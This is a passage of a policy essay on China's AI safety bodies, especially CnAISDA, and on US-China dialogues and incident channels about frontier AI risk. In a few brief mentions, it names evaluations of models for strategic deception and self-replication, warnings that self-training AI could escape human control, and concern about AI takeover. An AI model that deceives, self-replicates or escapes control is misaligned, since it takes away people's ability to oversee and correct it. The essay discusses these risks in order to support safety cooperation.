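Fu Ying made the public case for the new body in Paris and in the *South China Morning Post*. She acknowledged that geopolitical tension made scientific collaboration look unpromising, but urged the major AI powers to set aside a space for dealing with catastrophic risks. She also disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, arguing that although they may be easier to misuse, their openness helps people find problems. Her argument has some merit, but it also suits China, whose companies are among the leading developers of open models.

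### How the Seoul commitments reached China

At the Seoul summit, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. Zhipu AI signed at the time, and two other Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China published a domestic version with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. They promised to:

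- set up safety teams
- test their models
- protect data
- secure their software and hardware
- be more transparent
- do research on frontier safety.

CAICT, a Chinese government think tank that works closely with the alliance, then asked the companies to report by March 2025 on how they were carrying out the promises. In its request, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe how the two American companies plan to handle severe risks. This is some of the best evidence that foreign ideas reached Chinese institutions, because CAICT named the foreign examples it wanted companies to learn from.

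But Concordia AI found that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis than the Chinese ones on thresholds for critical risks, the part of the Seoul text that most limits a developer. A company that sets no thresholds can still set up a safety team and run tests, but it never has to say what result would make it hold back a model.

The alliance and CAICT released a revised version in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference reports that signatories now promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which the text does not define, and to take part in international dialogue. Five more companies joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. Concordia AI adds them to the original 17 for a total of 22, but DeepSeek did not take part in the second round, so that total may overstate support for the new text.

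The Chinese signatories did not keep their Seoul promises, which is a reason to want evidence of compliance with the domestic promises. CAICT collected summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any particular company was doing.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further than the companies. Its risk framework, written with Concordia AI and published in July 2025, sets red lines and earlier warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. An accompanying report evaluates 18 models against these thresholds. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, testing software from the British safety institute. Besides borrowing language, Chinese researchers thus used a foreign government's tool to look for the same dangers.

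### Explaining CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about AI safety reached China without a treaty, through well-connected experts who adapted them to Chinese politics. They call this a promising path for international coordination. Two other explanations are that Chinese experts were already worried, and that Beijing wanted to be included in international discussions.

Domestic concern began before Bletchley and can explain why Yao, Zeng and Xue wanted an institution. But they needed a foreign example to found a body that they introduced to the world as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute.

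The government's wish to take part in global discussions best explains its support for CnAISDA, as Singer and colleagues also conclude. CnAISDA launched in Paris rather than Beijing, and months later its website still existed only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese. At the launch, Xue said the association would help carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua I-AIIG, the institute he heads.

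The effect of foreign contact is harder to separate from the effect of a foreign example. Chinese experts could have read about the British institute and copied it without meeting anyone. The June 2024 panel and the wording that CnAISDA shares with IDAIS suggest that meetings mattered. Exclusion may have mattered too, since China's absence from the planned network gave it a practical reason to create an institute. The rival bids began months before the November meeting in San Francisco, so that meeting can't have started the process, but the Seoul statement came just before the June panel.

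The Carnegie study's strongest claim is that CnAISDA's experts may be influencing China's leaders. Singer and colleagues point to the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, whose official summary called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. This is possible, but the timing alone proves little. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University whom they do not profile, briefed the session. That July he warned publicly that AI which trains itself could go beyond human control. Concern about loss of control may therefore have reached the Politburo by another route.

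Foreign scientists have also met senior officials. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI takeover, visited Shanghai in July 2025 and met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member, as well as a vice minister of science. The official accounts confirm that they discussed safety, but don't specify which risks or report any decision.

Others doubt that experts have much influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter post from September 2025, says that academics debate AI governance intensely but much of the debate seems to have little effect on policy. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. These objections count more against hopes for binding limits on developers than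 against the claim that foreign ideas shaped CnAISDA, which required little of anyone in China.

### CnAISDA since its launch

In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

CnAISDA's first major event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The conference had never before devoted one of its main sessions to AI safety. Huo Fupeng, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said at the session that several institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support, which no official had publicly confirmed before. The head of CAICT warned at the same session that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

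At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai. Geopolitechs predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main international body for AI safety. That had not fully happened by 2026, as CnAISDA was still meeting foreigners and describing itself as China's representative. In March, CnAISDA experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026) reports that the visitors presented research on international agreements about extreme risks and on how to check that countries comply.

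CnAISDA also organised the closed meeting in July 2026 where Yao spoke against isolation. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), they discussed how to test frontier models and whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. These subjects were more practical than those at the Paris launch, but the organisers announced no agreement.

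The technical work presented at that meeting came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CnAISDA's other members also run tests under their own names. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round of assessments in June and July that companies could register their models for. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publish the results. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with a dangerous model can decline to take part.

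CnAISDA's experts may have more influence through their other jobs. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Wei Kai of CAICT both appear on CnAISDA's website. Zhou also chairs a national group on AI safety standards, and Wei is one of its vice-chairs. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could accept each other's test results. The other vice-chairs come from cybersecurity bodies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so Zhou will have to compete with their priorities when the group decides which standards to write.

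## What outsiders can contribute, and the objections

Chinese institutions now write their own risk frameworks and run their own tests. Outsiders can probably help them most with public tools and research that Chinese laboratories can use without a formal partnership. Meetings can also help if they bring in specialists earlier dialogues left out. Foreign money is the riskiest thing to offer, because it can discredit the people who accept it.

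### What Concordia asks for

Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia made four proposals early in 2024, in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*. They wanted China and other countries to:

- agree on joint measures against frontier risks, such as common safety standards and conditions under which developers would slow down or pause
- compare ways of governing AI, including licensing and outside audits
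- speed up technical safety research through academic exchange and more funding
- share the benefits of AI, for example by covering more local languages in new models.

Comparing rules seemed the easiest place to start. Two American senators had proposed a national oversight body, licences and mandatory incident reporting, and Chinese scholars had put similar provisions in a draft AI law. Both texts were only proposals, so each country could still borrow from the other.

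Sharing benefits does less to reduce catastrophic risk. Zhou, Ng and Tse included it partly because they thought dealing with the spread of dangerous models required involving developing countries. Sharing benefits also suits China's government, which presents itself as a champion of those countries.

By autumn 2025 Tse was asking for something closer to an emergency plan. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the major AI powers should agree on red lines, test models continuously for early signs of crossing them, and share the most relevant results. He said they should also decide in advance how to respond, for example by tightening security or requiring human oversight.

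The 2024 proposals mostly required people to talk, whereas Tse's later plan would require companies to tell foreigners how dangerous their best models are. Outsiders can design the tests and rehearse the response, but they can't make a company disclose its results.

### A framework from Shanghai

Tse also sees room for cooperation on risk management frameworks. The framework Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 illustrates what foreigners can supply and what Chinese institutions have to do themselves.

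Foreigners supplied precedents and a tool. American companies had already published similar plans, and the Seoul commitments had made risk thresholds an international expectation. The British safety institute had made its Inspect software available for anyone to use, so it did not have to approve the project or send anyone to Shanghai. The laboratory and Concordia then wrote the framework, chose the thresholds and tested models in seven areas of risk.

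Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception or on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai results showed them moving closer to American and British evaluators in the risks they studied and the methods they used. Foreigners can check the results more easily because Inspect is a familiar tool, though Inspect did not cause the shift in Chinese evaluations by itself.

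The framework's main weakness is that the laboratory can't impose it on the companies that build China's most widely used models. Foreign evaluators could add some pressure by rerunning the laboratory's tests on openly released Chinese models and publishing any differences. They wouldn't need access to China, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss a bad result that two independent teams had found.

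Companies have also worked together directly. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a nonprofit within a UN framework, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Baidu and Tencent among the organisations that helped write or review them. Employees of Ant Group wrote most of one standard. The other has five tests for "excessive agency", meant to prevent an AI system's actions from having unintended consequences. Writing standards gives engineers from rival companies a practical reason to cooperate, but the standards lower risk only if developers use them.

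### Who is missing from the dialogues

Convenors could help by organizing more dialogues on frontier safety, which was the main subject of only two of the eight AI dialogues in Concordia's 2024 count. Unofficial dialogues were common overall, with more than 40 on all subjects between the United States and China alone. But few experts in biosecurity or cybersecurity joined the ones on AI, even though governments worry most about misuse in these two fields.

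Concordia's count has since risen to 12, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Another general meeting of foreign policy experts would probably add little. A small meeting of virologists and people who test AI models could address questions that diplomats can't, such as which laboratory tasks a model would have to help with before it became dangerous. Tse likewise cites the combination of AI and biology as one example of a problem that experts are currently better placed to work on than governments.

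Former officials can carry ideas from such meetings to people in office. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that former officials joined academics and people from think tanks and industry at a dialogue in Beijing in October 2025. The China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese organisation, co-hosted this eighth round of the dialogue. The dialogue was about the digital economy, but organisers of safety dialogues could invite a similar mix of people.

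Some evidence suggests that unofficial talks can lead to official ones. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University with helping prepare the governments' first AI meeting in 2024. Both writers favour such talks, so their account needs support from the officials involved. R. David Edelman, an American participant in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, had been attending for seven years when he discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva*. Funders who want this kind of result will probably need to pay for repeated meetings over many years.

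Translators and analysts can help the two sides understand each other. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 official talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Someone who followed both governments closely might have warned them of this mismatch beforehand. Analysts can also explain what a Chinese official means by *anquan*, which is important for agreeing on what counts as a safety incident.

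### The official talks since May 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in AI Safety in China, Concordia described this as the end of a two-year freeze. The 2024 talks had led to one agreement later that year, that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

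The two governments described the new dialogue differently at first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state groups. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more.

After the September summit in Washington, the United States and China published nearly identical texts on the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments promised another exchange in or by November. The White House referred to the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI".

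In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

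Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump opposed worldwide rules. Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

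The incident channel may be the most useful of these results, but only if both governments set up procedures for using it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Outsiders could draft a definition of a serious incident and run exercises in which Chinese and American experts handle the same imaginary alert. Both governments could then use whatever worked without having to acknowledge its source.

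### The terms Chinese experts set

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. In May she recommended focusing on narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same danger, such as safety testing methods, shared terminology, joint or parallel exercises, and communication about incidents. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

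In a September essay posted by Tsinghua CISS, her centre, Xiao proposed starting with misuse, where she thought early results were most likely. The governments could name the kinds of critical infrastructure that AI-driven cyberattacks should spare and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable activities. She thought the main obstacles were political, and asked both sides not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions before talks.

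Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set three conditions for cooperation. It should be reciprocal, so that China and the United States both report incidents and share testing methods. It should be limited to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. It should also be open to developing countries.

For outsiders, reciprocity matters most. Cai wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. A foreign evaluator who arrives with a finished checklist for Chinese models will therefore probably get a worse reception than one who offers to test American models in the same way. Researchers also learn more from a test when they run it on both countries' models.

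Cai's limits on scope also serve China's interests. She doesn't want governments to use AI security to justify restricting open-source models, cloud services or the movement of talent, all of which help Chinese companies. But open-source models and cloud services can give criminals dangerous abilities, so talks that left them out would miss part of the problem.

Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague, wants other nuclear powers to join the nuclear agreement. He also wants China and the United States to turn it into detailed red lines, because he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Former officials and military experts have more to offer here than AI safety researchers.

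### Whether China will bargain without pressure

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that China won't negotiate in good faith while it thinks it can catch up. He says China treats safety talks as a way to get technology, has a poor record on arms control, and would probably break an agreement that nobody could verify.

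McGuire would limit the dialogue to safety while tightening export controls. He estimates that China is eight months behind and that stricter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on the United States.

His account of the 2024 talks is credible, since the Carnegie Endowment describes them similarly. Carnegie also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises. But it notes that China has since invested more in AI safety, and cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work. The 2024 delegation is therefore weak evidence of whom China would send now.

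The larger American lead in McGuire's plan would give China more reason to want limits but the United States less reason to accept any. Trump has been reluctant to add limits even with the present lead, and McGuire doesn't explain why a president with a larger one would agree to them.

Much of what outsiders can do is less demanding than the agreements McGuire has in mind. An incident channel or a shared test for biological misuse would leave both countries free to build more capable models. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in such cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. McGuire himself accepts that both countries want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and that talks could help prepare for later negotiations.

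The November statement on military AI is a partial test of McGuire's views. He had written that the two countries would not give up the advantages of AI in any military field except nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the statement covers all military decisions that use AI, but the countries could promise to keep humans "involved" without giving up any advantage, so it does not necessarily contradict McGuire.

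### Whether exchange could spread dangerous knowledge

Experts who discuss dangerous models may teach each other how to build them. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes two risks. Participants may spread knowledge that makes AI more useful for attacks, or they may accidentally reveal what their own country's systems can do. Despite these risks, the think tank did not oppose dialogue. An earlier report for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), also called such events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks.

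Choosing subjects carefully reduces the danger. Siddiqui et al. (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. They found considerable overlap on topics such as the transparency and reliability of AI systems, which people can discuss without revealing much about how to misuse a model.

The safest subjects to discuss are often the least relevant to catastrophe. Both sides would learn more about the danger from a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons than from a discussion of transparency, but the test could also show a malicious reader what to ask for. One solution is to divide the work. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that governments discuss tests for dangerous abilities, standards bodies handle reliability and resistance to attacks, and unofficial dialogues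 explore newer approaches to safety.

Researchers without government clearance can discuss when developers should test, who should see the results and what should happen after a bad result. They should keep test questions and methods for defeating safeguards out of open meetings. Discussing work that is already public, such as Inspect, adds little risk.

### Sanctions and politics

In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with those listed or transferring technology to them. The listing allows non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers notes that the exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American university's lawyers may well advise against a joint project even if it would be legal.

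Chinese politics creates similar caution. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Tse says that export controls have caused resentment in China's AI industry and are among the most significant obstacles to cooperation from the Chinese side.

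Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, but so far they have not been. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the September AI talks took place during trade consultations, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described new American limits on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Still, China agreed to talks in both 2023 and 2026 while export controls were in force, so the controls evidently don't rule out cooperation, though they make it harder.

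Other countries can keep contact going when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad. Britain and China began their own AI dialogue in 2025. Singapore, where Concordia has an office, has close ties to both powers, and more than 100 international experts helped write its first list of research priorities for AI safety. A British or Singaporean researcher may therefore be able to work with a Chinese laboratory when an American can't, although American rules can still apply to the technology they use.

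### Foreign money

A Chinese scientist who takes foreign money to argue for limits on AI is easy to portray as an agent of a rival. The scientist may then lose influence over the officials and companies that the funder hoped to reach. Foreign funding also carries legal risks. A law in force since 2017 requires foreign nonprofits that work in mainland China to register an office with the police or use a Chinese partner that files their activities. Chinese organisations may not take money for such activities from foreign nonprofits that have done neither.

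The suspicion has some basis, since funders choose which ideas to support. Disclosure helps, but it won't satisfy someone who objects to any foreign role. Funders can avoid much of the problem by paying for work outside China, such as translation, open testing software and research on how to verify agreements. Chinese researchers can then use the results without taking foreign money. For meetings inside China, a Chinese co-host that pays its own share offers some protection, and its willingness to pay is a rough sign that someone in China wants the meeting.
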